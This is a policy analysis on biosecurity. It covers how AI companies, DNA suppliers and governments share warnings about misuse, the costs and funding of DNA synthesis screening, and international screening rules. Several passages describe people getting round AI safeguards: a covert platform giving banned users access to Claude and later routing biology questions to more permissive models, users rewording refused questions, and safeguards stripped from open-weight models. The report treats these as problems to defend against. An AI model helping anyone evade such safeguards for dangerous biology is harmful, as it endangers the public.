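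## Sharing warnings between companies and government

A reviewer who refuses someone access to dangerous virus data may be the first to notice a threat, but usually has no power to investigate it. AI companies and DNA suppliers are in the same position, and anyone they turn away can try somewhere else. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. A warning therefore has to reach someone who can act on it, such as an investigator or another company with the same flaw.

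### Three kinds of warning

Who needs a warning depends on what it is about. A report about a suspicious person can lead to a criminal investigation, so few people should see it. A report about a weak safeguard should reach every company that uses something similar, and it does not need to name any customer. If a model has gained a dangerous ability, the government needs to know, and so does anyone whose safeguards the model could defeat. The table lists a proposed route for each type of warning.

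| Warning about | Sender | Receiver | Content | Deadline | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A suspicious user or customer | AI company, DNA supplier or laboratory | The FBI or its foreign equivalent | Who the person is, what they did and what remains uncertain | Within hours if harm seems imminent, otherwise two working days | Whether to keep records, watch for more or drop the matter |
| A weakness in a safeguard | Whoever finds it | Every company likely to share it | How to reproduce the fault and how serious it is | At once to those who can fix it, and to the public after the fix | Which companies have fixed it and whether the fix works |
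| A new model capability | Developer or outside tester | Government testers and the operators of affected safeguards | The test result, the conditions and the safeguards at risk | Before release, or within days if someone finds it later | Whether secret information changes the assessment |

A company that never gets feedback cannot tell whether it is reporting too much or too little. Whoever receives the reports also needs staff to respond to them, which a reporting requirement alone does not provide.

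### What companies have disclosed about suspicious users

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. It banned the accounts involved but does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

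In May 2026, Anthropic's safety software blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The company traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Claude is not offered. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with affected AI companies and government authorities.

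The operator returned within days and later changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic does not say what the recipients did with its warning, so it is unclear from this case whether the warning was too late, too vague or ignored.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Reporting them all to the police would mostly have named people doing legitimate work. Anthropic does not say how many accounts it closed over biology or how many users it referred to the police.

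*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* investigation into questions that users around the world asked in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the same investigation, reports that OpenAI banned the accounts but did not alert the authorities. One user had asked how to make the poison ricin and said something about killing their parents. No federal rule requires AI companies to report such users.

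In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI promises to notify law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It seems plausible that the ricin user met this standard, but outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI assessed the threat or whether the same rule applied at the time.

Imminence is a poor test for deciding whether to refer a biological weapons threat to the police. Someone may need months to learn the methods and obtain materials, so the danger may not look imminent until late in the process. A company should refer a credible threat of mass biological harm even if the person seems far from carrying it out. It should also publish how many accounts it closes over biology, how many it refers to the police and how many bans it reverses.

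### The channels that exist now

**Between AI companies.** The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs an information-sharing agreement that its members signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participating companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, but may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as testing models. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, and the Forum has used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology prompts that could serve good or bad purposes.

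The agreement is better suited to sharing warnings about flaws in models than about dangerous users. It defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, which may leave out someone who asks dangerous questions from an ordinary account. DNA suppliers do not take part, and the Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, notes that the agreement's full text is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company faces any consequence for keeping a serious flaw to itself.

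HHS advises DNA suppliers to contact the FBI when they cannot resolve concerns about an order, and NSTM-6 will require certified suppliers and verified screeners to report to the FBI. AI companies can also contact the FBI, but they decide when to do so.

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But suspicious activity by a user who has harmed nobody would not normally count as an incident.

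The Frontier Model Forum thinks companies should generally report near misses voluntarily. It argues that a broad duty to report would make serious cases harder to spot and discourage companies from sharing early signs of trouble. This is reasonable for minor faults, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they benefit from a narrow definition of what must be reported. Legislators could require companies to report only near misses that involve a credible route to mass casualties. Anthropic (2026) has itself proposed that governments require developers to disclose risks and incidents on an ongoing basis.

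**Rewards for finding flaws.** In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's biological safeguards across a whole set of test questions. Rewards give skilled outsiders a reason to report a flaw instead of selling it or showing it off. However, secrecy rules can stop the finder from warning other companies whose models have the same flaw. The company that pays the reward should therefore have to report the flaw to those companies and tell the finder when it has done so.

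Reward schemes can also attract criminals. Anthropic describes a hacker who claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he was also extorting. He appeared to search other people's submissions for information about his targets. A store of unfixed biological jailbreaks would be at least as attractive, so companies need to restrict access to it and delete details they no longer need.

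**Industry warning centres.** Banking, health care and other industries have information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) for cybersecurity. A member that suffers an attack sends evidence to its centre, where analysts look for patterns and warn the other members, usually without naming the victim. A similar centre for biosecurity could include AI companies, DNA suppliers and contract laboratories. It would have to handle personal information more carefully, because its warnings may name a person as a suspect rather than just identify a malicious file or internet address.

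Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, is interested in combining signs of misuse from different biology suppliers. It is still looking to develop ways of relaying such signs to law enforcement, which Monrad and colleagues call "an increasingly crucial complement" to refusals and access controls.

### Why companies hold back

Companies have good reason to be cautious about reporting customers. People who ask about pathogens may be students, novelists or frightened patients, and a police visit could harm them even if the officer soon sees the mistake. A trained reviewer should therefore examine the conversation before the company reports anyone, and the company should send only the relevant parts.

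Privacy protections can also help people hide. The covert platform in the chikungunya case used a service under which nobody kept the content of conversations, so investigators had less to examine. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary to offer advanced biological abilities safely. A company could limit the intrusion by keeping only the conversations its safety software flags, deleting them after a fixed period, and recording each time an employee opens one.

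Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets, but they can usually describe an attack without explaining how their own safeguards work. Competition law is a greater problem for warnings about customers, because rivals that agree to refuse the same person may be organising an illegal boycott. To reduce that risk, companies should share facts and decide separately whether to serve the customer. They should also keep prices, sales and product plans out of the exchange.

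Classification is mostly an obstacle to warnings from the government to companies. As with secret test results, the government can issue an unclassified version, which would leave out the source and tell companies what to look for. Without such versions, companies would pass information to the government and get little back, and many would eventually put less effort into their reports.

An attacker can also learn from any warning. The owner of a closed account learns that the company has noticed, and a detailed public report can reveal how it did so. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and some of the biological details in its five cases. The Microsoft researchers who found the weakness in DNA screening also waited for developers to fix it before publishing. Investigators who want to watch a suspect may ask a company to delay a ban, but the company should still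 block dangerous answers.

### What legal protection should cover

Fear of lawsuits and penalties affects decisions about sharing warnings. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part exposes them to new reporting duties. Congress dealt with similar fears in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they shared information about hacking. Companies first had to remove personal information not directly related to the threat. A warning about a suspicious biology customer does not fit that law well, since the customer may not have attacked any computer.

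A law on sharing biosecurity warnings would have to protect companies from lawsuits by customers they report in good faith, and from competition-law claims for sharing information. It would also have to protect employees from dismissal if they report a danger that their managers want to ignore, and outside researchers from lawsuits or prosecution for testing a safeguard within agreed limits. The law should keep shared trade secrets out of freedom-of-information releases and make clear when a company may disclose private conversations. US privacy law lets communications providers disclose messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but a slow-moving biological plot may not qualify.

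The protection should apply only if the sender honestly and reasonably believes the warning, limits the personal details and sends it to an approved recipient. A company that reports a flaw should still be held responsible if it fails to fix it. Regulators could agree not to use the report as evidence for a penalty but remain free to investigate the underlying failure.

### A closed account and a refused order

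Suppose Alex, who runs a small start-up, spends two weeks asking a chatbot about a dangerous virus and rewording the questions it refuses to answer. The AI company closes the account. Alex has not threatened anyone, so the company sees no imminent harm and does not call the police. A month later, Alex orders DNA from a supplier, whose software matches it to the same virus. Alex cannot show that anyone has approved the research, so the supplier refuses the order.

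A start-up working on a vaccine could innocently ask clumsy questions and have poor paperwork. But the closed account and the refused order together deserve a closer look, and no current channel would reliably connect them. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement might let the AI company warn other AI companies, but not the DNA supplier. The FBI would learn of the refused order if the supplier reported it, but of the closed account only if the AI company also chose to report. Even then, an analyst would have to match a chatbot user's email address to a start-up's DNA order.

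An example with invented numbers shows what connecting account closures to refused DNA orders could add. Suppose an AI company closes 1,008 accounts over biology, and eight belong to people planning harm. A closed account has less than a 1% chance of belonging to a dangerous person. Suppose DNA suppliers later refuse orders from four of those eight people and from ten of the 1,000 innocent ones. Of the 14 people with both a closed account and a refused order, four are dangerous, or about 29%. That is enough to justify an investigation, but most of the 14 are innocent.

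Companies could find out whether they had flagged the same person without giving each other lists of suspects. Participants in the Paris workshop described by Attal-Juncqua and colleagues called for privacy-preserving information sharing between the AI and biosecurity communities. For example, a neutral body could compare encrypted names, email addresses and payment details, and reveal a person's identity only if two companies had independently flagged them. A trained reviewer would then ask both companies for their evidence and decide whether to contact the FBI. The system would miss people who used different details each time, so it would work best if both companies had properly checked their customers' identities.

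If the suspicion is mistaken, Alex can appeal the ban, but the AI company that imposed it also decides the appeal. Alex can also send the supplier better evidence or try another supplier. Alex would find it much harder to learn whether either company had contacted the FBI, or to correct what they had said.

A matching service should therefore notify Alex as soon as doing so would no longer endanger an investigation. If Alex appeals, a reviewer who played no part in the original decision should hear the appeal within a fixed time, such as 30 days. If Alex wins, the service should send a correction to everyone who received the warning. It should also delete unproven suspicions after a set period unless investigators have opened a case. Winning the appeal would not entitle Alex to the DNA, because the supplier would still need evidence of a legitimate use.

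## Paying for the work and keeping the checkers independent

Reviewing suspicious DNA orders, hearing appeals like Alex's, testing AI models and auditing their developers all take skilled staff. Whoever pays those staff may influence what they find. DNA screening has the most detailed cost estimates of any part of the system.

### Weighing the cost of screening against a rare disaster

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published a cost-benefit analysis of mandatory screening in December 2025. The analysis found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, according to *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026). The benefits come from making pandemics, toxin releases and other biological incidents less likely.

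RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) adapts CLTR's model. The adapted model has more than 200 uncertain inputs, including salaries, the growth of the DNA market and the share of suppliers that would comply. RAND ran it 1,000 times, each time drawing a plausible value for each input and calculating the costs and benefits over ten years compared with current practice.

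RAND values preventing a disaster by multiplying four numbers: the chance that it happens in a given year, the chance that it starts with a DNA order in the EU, the chance that screening stops it, and the harm it would do. The harm includes a price for each year of healthy life lost. The table gives the ten-year averages.

| Policy | Annual cost | Annual benefit | Annual net benefit (90% range) | Share of attacks stopped |
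|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €38 million | €180 million | €140 million (−€40 million to €720 million) | 1% |
| Condition of EU research funding | €140 million | €920 million | €780 million (−€70 million to €3.25 billion) | 6% |
| Mandatory screening | €660 million | €4.1 billion | €3.5 billion (−€400 million to €14 billion) | 35% |

RAND's summary gives a higher annual average for mandatory screening, €4.6 billion, but its detailed results show that this figure is for 2036 alone. Based on the ten-year averages, mandatory screening returns about €6 for every €1.

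Most of the benefit comes from preventing a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. RAND assumes a roughly 1% to 1.5% chance of one in 2027, drawing on a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts, and estimates the harm to the EU at €12 trillion to €28 trillion. A 1% chance of losing €20 trillion is an expected loss of €200 billion a year. RAND estimates that mandatory screening would bring a total benefit of €2.9 billion in 2027, less than 2% of that loss. Screening can therefore pay for itself by preventing a small part of the risk, but only if the risk is close to the experts' estimates.

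RAND calculates that mandatory screening would fail the cost-benefit test if the annual chance of such a pandemic were below 0.06%. The experts' estimate of that chance could be ten times too high and the policy would still be worth its cost. The policy would also fail the test if fewer than 20% of those covered complied, or if more than 11% of research stopped or left the EU. RAND estimates that 0.6% would.

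These margins are reassuring, but each one assumes that the rest of the model is right. If the chance of a pandemic and the harm it would do were both a quarter of what RAND assumes, the benefit from preventing pandemics would fall to a sixteenth, which is close to the break-even point. Costs exceeded benefits in about 7% of the simulations, mostly because those simulations drew a low pandemic risk. There is no long record of engineered pandemics to check the experts' forecast against.

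The European result is also weak confirmation of the British one, because the studies share a model and an author. Richard Bruns worked on the European study, *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (Zakaria, Franchi and colleagues, 2026), and the website of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience lists him as a co-author of the UK study's annexes. Hovde and colleagues expect similar results in the United States because few of the inputs are specific to Britain, but they did not run the model with American figures.

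The British government has neither endorsed nor rejected CLTR's estimate. When asked about it in February, the minister Lord Vallance said that the science department had invited CLTR to present the analysis and was still monitoring how many suppliers followed its voluntary guidance (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026).

### What a supplier pays

Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1% of them, and a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each flag. Reviewing the 1,000 flags would take 500 hours, or more than twelve full working weeks for one person. If only one flagged order is dangerous, the other 999 flags are false alarms.

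The 1% rate is plausible under a mandatory system. People responsible for compliance and legal risk at screening companies told RAND to expect suppliers to flag between 0.5% and 4% of orders and to release at least 95% of those after review. At 4%, the same supplier would need 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time job.

Small suppliers need less review time but still have to install the software, train staff and prepare for audits. The next table assumes that these fixed costs are €50,000 a year for any supplier and that review costs €100 an hour.

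| | Large supplier | Small supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a year | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged orders | 1,000 | 20 |
| Hours of review | 500 | 10 |
| Cost of review | €50,000 | €1,000 |
| Fixed costs | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Total cost | €100,000 | €51,000 |
| Cost per order | €1.00 | €25.50 |

RAND uses a higher review cost of €100 per flagged order, which would double the large supplier's review bill. It calls the €100 figure conservative and notes that some companies put the cost of a customer check at $20.

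A tool that flagged half as many orders without missing more dangerous ones would save the large supplier 250 hours, or €25,000 a year. If a shared service had already vetted the customers behind 60% of flagged orders, and this cut the review of each of those orders from 30 minutes to 10, the supplier would save 200 hours with its existing tool. With both improvements, review would take 150 hours instead of 500.

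Hovde and colleagues propose a shared check of this kind. The government would securely give approved screeners its list of institutions registered to work with select agents, and screeners would exempt researchers with a proven reason to order dangerous sequences. A complete exemption seems unwise because it would also help an insider or someone using a stolen account. Screeners could shorten the customer check for these researchers but still examine every sequence.

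Neither improvement would save the small supplier much, because 98% of its costs are fixed. It would save more by outsourcing the work. An outside service that charged €5 an order, with no fixed fee, would cut its bill from €51,000 to €10,000. Some screening companies already offer to handle the whole process. An early proposal, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction*, called for a shared international system that would cost less and be open to new suppliers.

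Free screening software has no licence fee, but it still needs reviewers, and developers have to keep updating it. Hindustan Times points out that someone must fund those updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers use them. Screening may also take a growing share of revenue as DNA gets cheaper, since reviewers' wages are unlikely to fall with it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy published through the US think tank IFP, notes that the material for a viral genome that cost $300,000 to synthesise in 2002 now costs less than $1,000.

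A clear standard could save money even before anyone improves the software. Hovde and colleagues interviewed DNA suppliers and the scientists who buy from them, and nearly all said the biggest cost came from not knowing what counts as good enough. Suppliers did not know how much to spend, and scientists did not know which orders a supplier would question or what documents it would ask for.

### The public share

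In RAND's model of mandatory screening, EU and national authorities pay about 3% of the total cost, less than €20 million a year on average. Suppliers spend €270 million on screening and researchers spend €69 million on compliance. The largest cost, €310 million, is the value of legitimate research that screening delays, changes, drives abroad or prevents.

Suppliers may pass their costs on to customers. RAND estimates that the full cost of ordering synthetic DNA would then rise by about 20%. This would add at most 0.2% to research budgets, because DNA usually accounts for less than 1% of them.

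The public share of funding is small but hard to replace, because the government's work determines whether private spending achieves anything. NTI points out that NSTM-6, the new US policy on DNA purchases, makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

If the money falls short, NIST will have to certify suppliers more slowly, test them less thoroughly or rely more on what they say about themselves. The last option would be the easiest to hide and would bring back the main weakness of the 2024 framework. The shortage could also affect AI testing, because CAISI is part of NIST and may have to compete with DNA screening for money and biologists.

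To judge whether an agency can do this work, legislators should ask how many biologists and engineers it can assign to screening or model testing, how many suppliers or models they can test in a year, and how long they can spend on each. The agency's total budget is a poor guide. Legislators should also fund the work for several years at a time, because specialists are unlikely to leave secure jobs for a programme that may end with the next budget.

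OpenAI and Anthropic will supply two-thirds of the funding for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab if they pay all they have promised. This reliance matters less while the lab works on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines, but it would create a serious conflict of interest if ministers later asked the lab to judge those companies' models.

### What non-profits do and who funds them

Non-profits do much of the work that governments and companies have left undone, and one organisation often does several kinds of it. CLTR, for example, wrote the UK cost estimate and sits on a government advisory panel. In October 2023 it ran a screening workshop for the science department, as Nelson and Rose describe in *Report launch*.

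| Function | Example | Conflict to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Building tools | IBBIS developed the Common Mechanism, a free screening program | The builder may advise on a standard that its own tool has to meet |
| Testing | SecureBio tests AI models before release | The tester needs access from the company and sometimes takes its money |
| Convening | CLTR brought companies, academics and officials together | The host chooses the guests and summarises what they said |
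| Helping people comply | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran an information hub on the 2024 US framework | The adviser may become reluctant to criticise the policy |
| Campaigning | FAI helped to organise the open letter for mandatory screening | The campaigner may play down evidence against its proposal |
| Scrutinising | SecureBio and RAND re-examined the laboratory trial with novices | The reviewer may share a funder with the people it reviews |

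Philanthropy pays for some of this. Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity funder, commissioned RAND's European cost study. It also produced the strategy that IFP published in June 2026, which sets goals for DNA screening by 2030. In November it hired Tessa Alexanian to run its DNA security programme. She had spent several years building the Common Mechanism and advising on screening policy. Sentinel therefore pays for research on screening, campaigns for more screening and employs one of the people who know the tools best.

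A private funder can move faster than a government and can support work that has no commercial customer. But it can also leave gaps that nobody has a duty to fill. Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesis machines, although Sentinel considers this work necessary to meet its goals. They add that Sentinel may give screening a lower priority if technical advances make it less effective. That is sensible for a funder, but it could leave suppliers using free software that nobody has the money to maintain.

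### How money and careers can bend judgement

When a few donors support many experts, readers can mistake one opinion for several. CLTR, RAND and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), where Hovde and Weathers work, all consider screening good value, but all three rely on versions of the same model, and ARI and Sentinel both campaign for screening. A legislator who hears that the three organisations agree might think that each had calculated the value separately.

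There is no evidence that Sentinel changed RAND's results. RAND names the funder, says it has policies to protect its independence, and publishes the conditions under which screening would not be worth its cost. Donors are more likely to bias which questions get funded. A donor that believes in screening will probably fund a study of its benefits before one of whether the money spent on screening would save more lives if it went to hospitals or vaccine developers.

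Organisations can also hold several roles at once. RAND Europe, the part of RAND that wrote the Sentinel-funded study, is surveying DNA suppliers for Britain's government about how they apply the government's voluntary screening guidance. Its study had already found that mandatory screening has much larger benefits than voluntary guidance. RAND Europe's knowledge of the subject is an advantage, but the government should publish the survey questions and anonymised answers so that others can check the conclusions.

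Staff take knowledge and loyalties with them when they change jobs. Steph Guerra moved from NIST to RAND, and Alexanian moved from building the Common Mechanism to working for Sentinel, a funder. If Sentinel considers a grant for the Common Mechanism or a rival to it, someone other than Alexanian should decide. Officials and funders' staff can stay out of decisions about their recent employers, but long bans on changing jobs would be a mistake in a field this small.

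Payment can influence screening companies too. Hopkins recommends expanding the US industry of third-party screening companies, which would help small suppliers. But suppliers pay these companies and have to spend time on every order they flag. In the example above, the large supplier saves €25,000 a year by switching to a screener that flags half as many orders, even if it flags fewer because it misses more threats. NIST's tests therefore have to be good enough to distinguish a more accurate screener from one that misses threats.

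### Whether uniform rules would favour large suppliers

Established companies can also influence the rules in their own favor. RAND warns that badly designed government rules may burden smaller suppliers disproportionately.

Hovde and colleagues reply that regulatory capture is unlikely in this market. Four large companies control much of the bulk trade in DNA, but they compete fiercely, and their advantage comes from manufacturing at scale. Dozens of smaller suppliers make long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a small part of the cost. Free screening tools are available, and many suppliers already screen because their customers have federal grants. Regulators could also require less paperwork from small companies that work closely with each customer.

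This is a good answer to the claim that screening would drive most small suppliers out of business. The €25.50 charge in the table would hardly matter on a specialised gene that sells for €2,000, though it would be a heavy burden on a €50 order. The answer is less convincing about audits, which free software does not pay for. It also leaves out a form of capture that would not harm small suppliers. Large and small companies could jointly press for a narrow definition of dangerous sequences, and competition between them would not prevent this, because they all save money when the software flags fewer orders.

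Lighter paperwork for small suppliers is reasonable as long as they have to catch the same dangerous orders as large ones. A small supplier that knows a customer well may learn more than a form would reveal, but a start-up with only a few customers has a strong incentive not to offend any of them. Regulators should therefore send test orders to both small and large suppliers.

### Separating the payer from the checker

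Several remedies can weaken the link between who pays and what the checker finds.

| Remedy | How it works | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | The law makes companies pay according to their size | Funding does not depend on goodwill or the annual budget | The industry may demand influence in return |
| Pooled fund | Several payers contribute, and an independent board spends the money | No single payer can reward or punish a tester | Voluntary contributors can leave, and someone has to choose the board |
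| Random assignment | A public body picks the auditor by lot from a qualified list | Companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor | There may be too few qualified auditors |
| Disclosure | Experts publish their funding, past employers and agreements with companies | Readers can judge possible bias | The conflict itself remains |

A levy would suit DNA screening because it can protect small suppliers. Suppose each of the two suppliers in the example needs an audit that costs €20,000. If each pays for its own, the small supplier pays €10 per order and the large one pays €0.20. If they split the total in proportion to their orders, both pay about €0.39 per order. A low rate could also raise a useful sum. Hovde and colleagues cite an estimate that the US market for DNA synthesis was worth $1.6 billion in 2024, so a 1% levy would have raised about $16 million. However, Congress would have to approve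 the levy, and charging only DNA suppliers would let AI companies avoid paying for a danger that their products may increase.

AI companies could pay a levy into a pooled fund for model testing. At 0.01% of revenue, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would pay $2 million a year. Companies would owe the levy whatever the testers found, which protects the testers' independence better than a promise not to link payment to results. The fund's board should include scientists and public representatives, but nobody who works for a contributor. Philanthropies could also contribute, which would make the fund less dependent on any one donor's strategy.

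Random assignment works only if there are enough auditors. If a list has three organisations and two are excluded because they recently worked for the company, only one can be drawn. Biological testing of AI models has almost that few auditors now, so a pooled fund should first pay to train more testers. DNA screening could adopt random assignment sooner because auditors can use standard test orders and do not need access to an unreleased AI model. The public body should also set the fee, or a company could still reward an auditor it liked with extra work.

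Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and could begin immediately. A useful statement would include the funder's name, whether the funder chose the research question or saw the draft, and the authors' recent employers. For cost estimates, it should also include whether the model is new or adapted from an earlier study.

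## Making standards work across borders

A country can audit every DNA supplier on its territory and still not control what its residents buy, because they can order from abroad. Customs officers cannot easily identify dangerous DNA, since a tube of it looks the same whatever the sequence. No binding global standard requires all suppliers to apply the same checks, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, so the scrutiny an order receives can depend more on where the customer places it than on how dangerous it is.

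AI models cross borders even more easily. The European Union can order a company to withdraw a model, but it cannot delete copies of published weights from computers elsewhere. ChinaTalk reports that leading Chinese models, many of them open, match Western ones on tests of potentially dangerous biological abilities but have much weaker safeguards. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests to make bioweapons less reliably than US models did. Better refusals would stop some casual users, but people can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open-weight model wherever its developer is based. Each country therefore depends on DNA suppliers in other countries to catch dangerous orders from people whom the models' safeguards did not stop.

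### Where the suppliers are

ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34% but does not show how it reached the figure. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA and places 33% of them in China. Because the two shares are close, ChinaTalk's figure probably covers the same part of the market, which excludes companies that make only short pieces of DNA.

A broader count gives China a smaller share. *India's DNA synthesis landscape* (Namdeo and Ameneiros, 2026) counts companies that make custom DNA or RNA in their own country, using a global map of DNA companies published in 2025 by IBBIS, the biosecurity non-profit. India's 31 companies are about 9% of the total, which implies around 340 companies worldwide and a Chinese share of about 22%.

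| | Gene-length suppliers (IFP) | All custom suppliers (IBBIS map) |
|---|---|---|
| World total | About 200 | About 340 (calculated) |
| China | 33% | 77 companies, about 22% |
| United States | 25% | 111 companies, about 32% |
| European Union | 11% | Not given |
| India | Not given | 31 companies, about 9% |

Both counts treat a giant manufacturer and a tiny one as equal, so neither shows how much of the world's DNA comes from China.

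The map lists more than 700 companies, counting resellers and distributors. Only 69 of them have screening that an outsider can identify from public information, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). ChinaTalk reports that firms with about 80% of global capacity already screen voluntarily. Both can be true if the largest firms screen and most small ones don't, though some small firms may also screen without saying so.

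IFP modeled a malicious buyer and found that screening does little good when few suppliers do it, but that the benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%. By IFP's figures, the United States and the EU together have only 36% of gene-length suppliers, and adding China brings the total to about 70%. Voluntary screening elsewhere would add to both figures, but American and European laws alone would probably leave coverage too low.

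### Rules outside the United States

In 2024, *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* noted that no country legally required suppliers to screen orders. Several governments have since proposed such a requirement.

In October 2024, Britain published guidance that asks suppliers to check customers and sequences and also covers benchtop machines. IFP reports that a 2025 British biological security strategy named mandatory screening a priority. But as of February 2026, the government was still only monitoring compliance with the voluntary guidance. Hopkins points out that Britain also does not tie research grants to screening, as the United States does, so a supplier that ignores the guidance faces no comparable loss of business.

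In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening mandatory, require suppliers to report suspicious transactions, and require manufacturers to build screening into benchtop machines. Hopkins expects the EU to adopt it in 2027. Member states would enforce it, so a careless supplier could settle in the country with the weakest inspectors and sell to customers in all the others.

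New Zealand included screening in its Gene Technology Bill, a wider reform of its genetic modification rules. The bill had stalled by early 2026 because of a dispute over genetically modified organisms. Governments that want screening soon would do better to legislate for it separately.

China has no mandatory national screening system. ChinaTalk thinks parts of China's Biosecurity Law could plausibly be read as calling for one, but an implied duty is hard to enforce. Chinese scientists can also base codes of conduct on the voluntary Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, has endorsed.

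China's AI rules are stricter, but they were not written for biology. The Indian Express article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is only guidance. The binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, and they let regulators inspect training data and algorithms. These rules may therefore not cover a biological model that a laboratory shares only with other researchers.

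| | Legal force | Coverage | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance | Suppliers, their customers and benchtop machines | No required audit |
| European Union | Proposed law, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, and benchtop machines | National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk |
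| New Zealand | Stalled bill that would make violations an offence | Suppliers, their customers and benchtop machines | A regulator would approve and oversee suppliers |
| China | No explicit duty to screen | Companies that choose to screen | Members of the industry consortium vouch for themselves |

The Chinese suppliers BGI, GenScript and Tsingke belong to that consortium, the IGSC. Membership is weak evidence of good screening in any country. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of 13 IGSC members, shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to a fictitious organisation. IFP says that experts hotly debated the study's methods, but that several unpublished studies also found inadequate screening across the industry.

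### Whether American purchasing rules will spread screening

Hopkins argues that the American market can spread DNA screening without a treaty. US customers buy about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers that wanted their business would have to follow American rules. Hopkins estimates that this could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. IFP found a German supplier that had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants.

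That estimate depends on a rule covering the whole American market. The new US policy, NSTM-6, applies only to recipients of federal life sciences funding, but pharmaceutical companies and contract manufacturers make up much of the demand. If, for illustration, federally funded laboratories made half of all American purchases, the policy would cover only 15% to 20% of world demand. The Senate bill, S. 3741, fits Hopkins's argument much better because it would bind foreign companies that sell to any American customer.

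The Chinese members of the IGSC are also poor evidence that purchasing rules work. BGI joined in 2017, seven years before the US government attached a screening condition to research grants. It more likely joined to protect its reputation.

Foreign suppliers that sell only in their own countries have no American business to lose. Namdeo and Ameneiros found that no Indian company belonged to the IGSC, and the companies they surveyed generally asked customers for the name of a gene without screening its sequence. IBBIS interviewed researchers in 15 African countries, who reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used. The American condition has not yet been properly tested, because its status was uncertain for most of 2025 and 2026. Even a stable policy would mainly influence exporters, and a malicious buyer could look for a small supplier that serves only its local market.

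### Ways to align national rules

ISO 20688-2 gives every country the same text to refer to, but ISO cannot make anyone follow it. A government has to write the standard into law, or buyers have to require it in contracts, and someone has to check compliance. The screening provisions are in this part of the standard, which covers longer DNA, while a separate part covers the production and quality of pieces up to about 250 bases. A supplier could therefore meet the ISO standard and still fall short of NSTM-6, which requires screening from 50 nucleotides.

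A government with a large market can make foreign suppliers follow its rules as a condition of selling there, without waiting for their own governments to act. Its regulator must be able to test those suppliers, for example by sending them disguised orders. Otherwise, companies can gain access just by signing a form. This method is of little use to small countries, because a supplier can ignore their rules and lose few sales.

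Under mutual recognition, a supplier that passes an assessment in one country does not have to repeat it in another. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that conflicting national requirements may burden suppliers. Suppose a supplier with 2,000 orders a year sells in three markets that each require a separate €20,000 audit. Auditing would cost €30 per order, compared with €10 if all three accepted the same audit.

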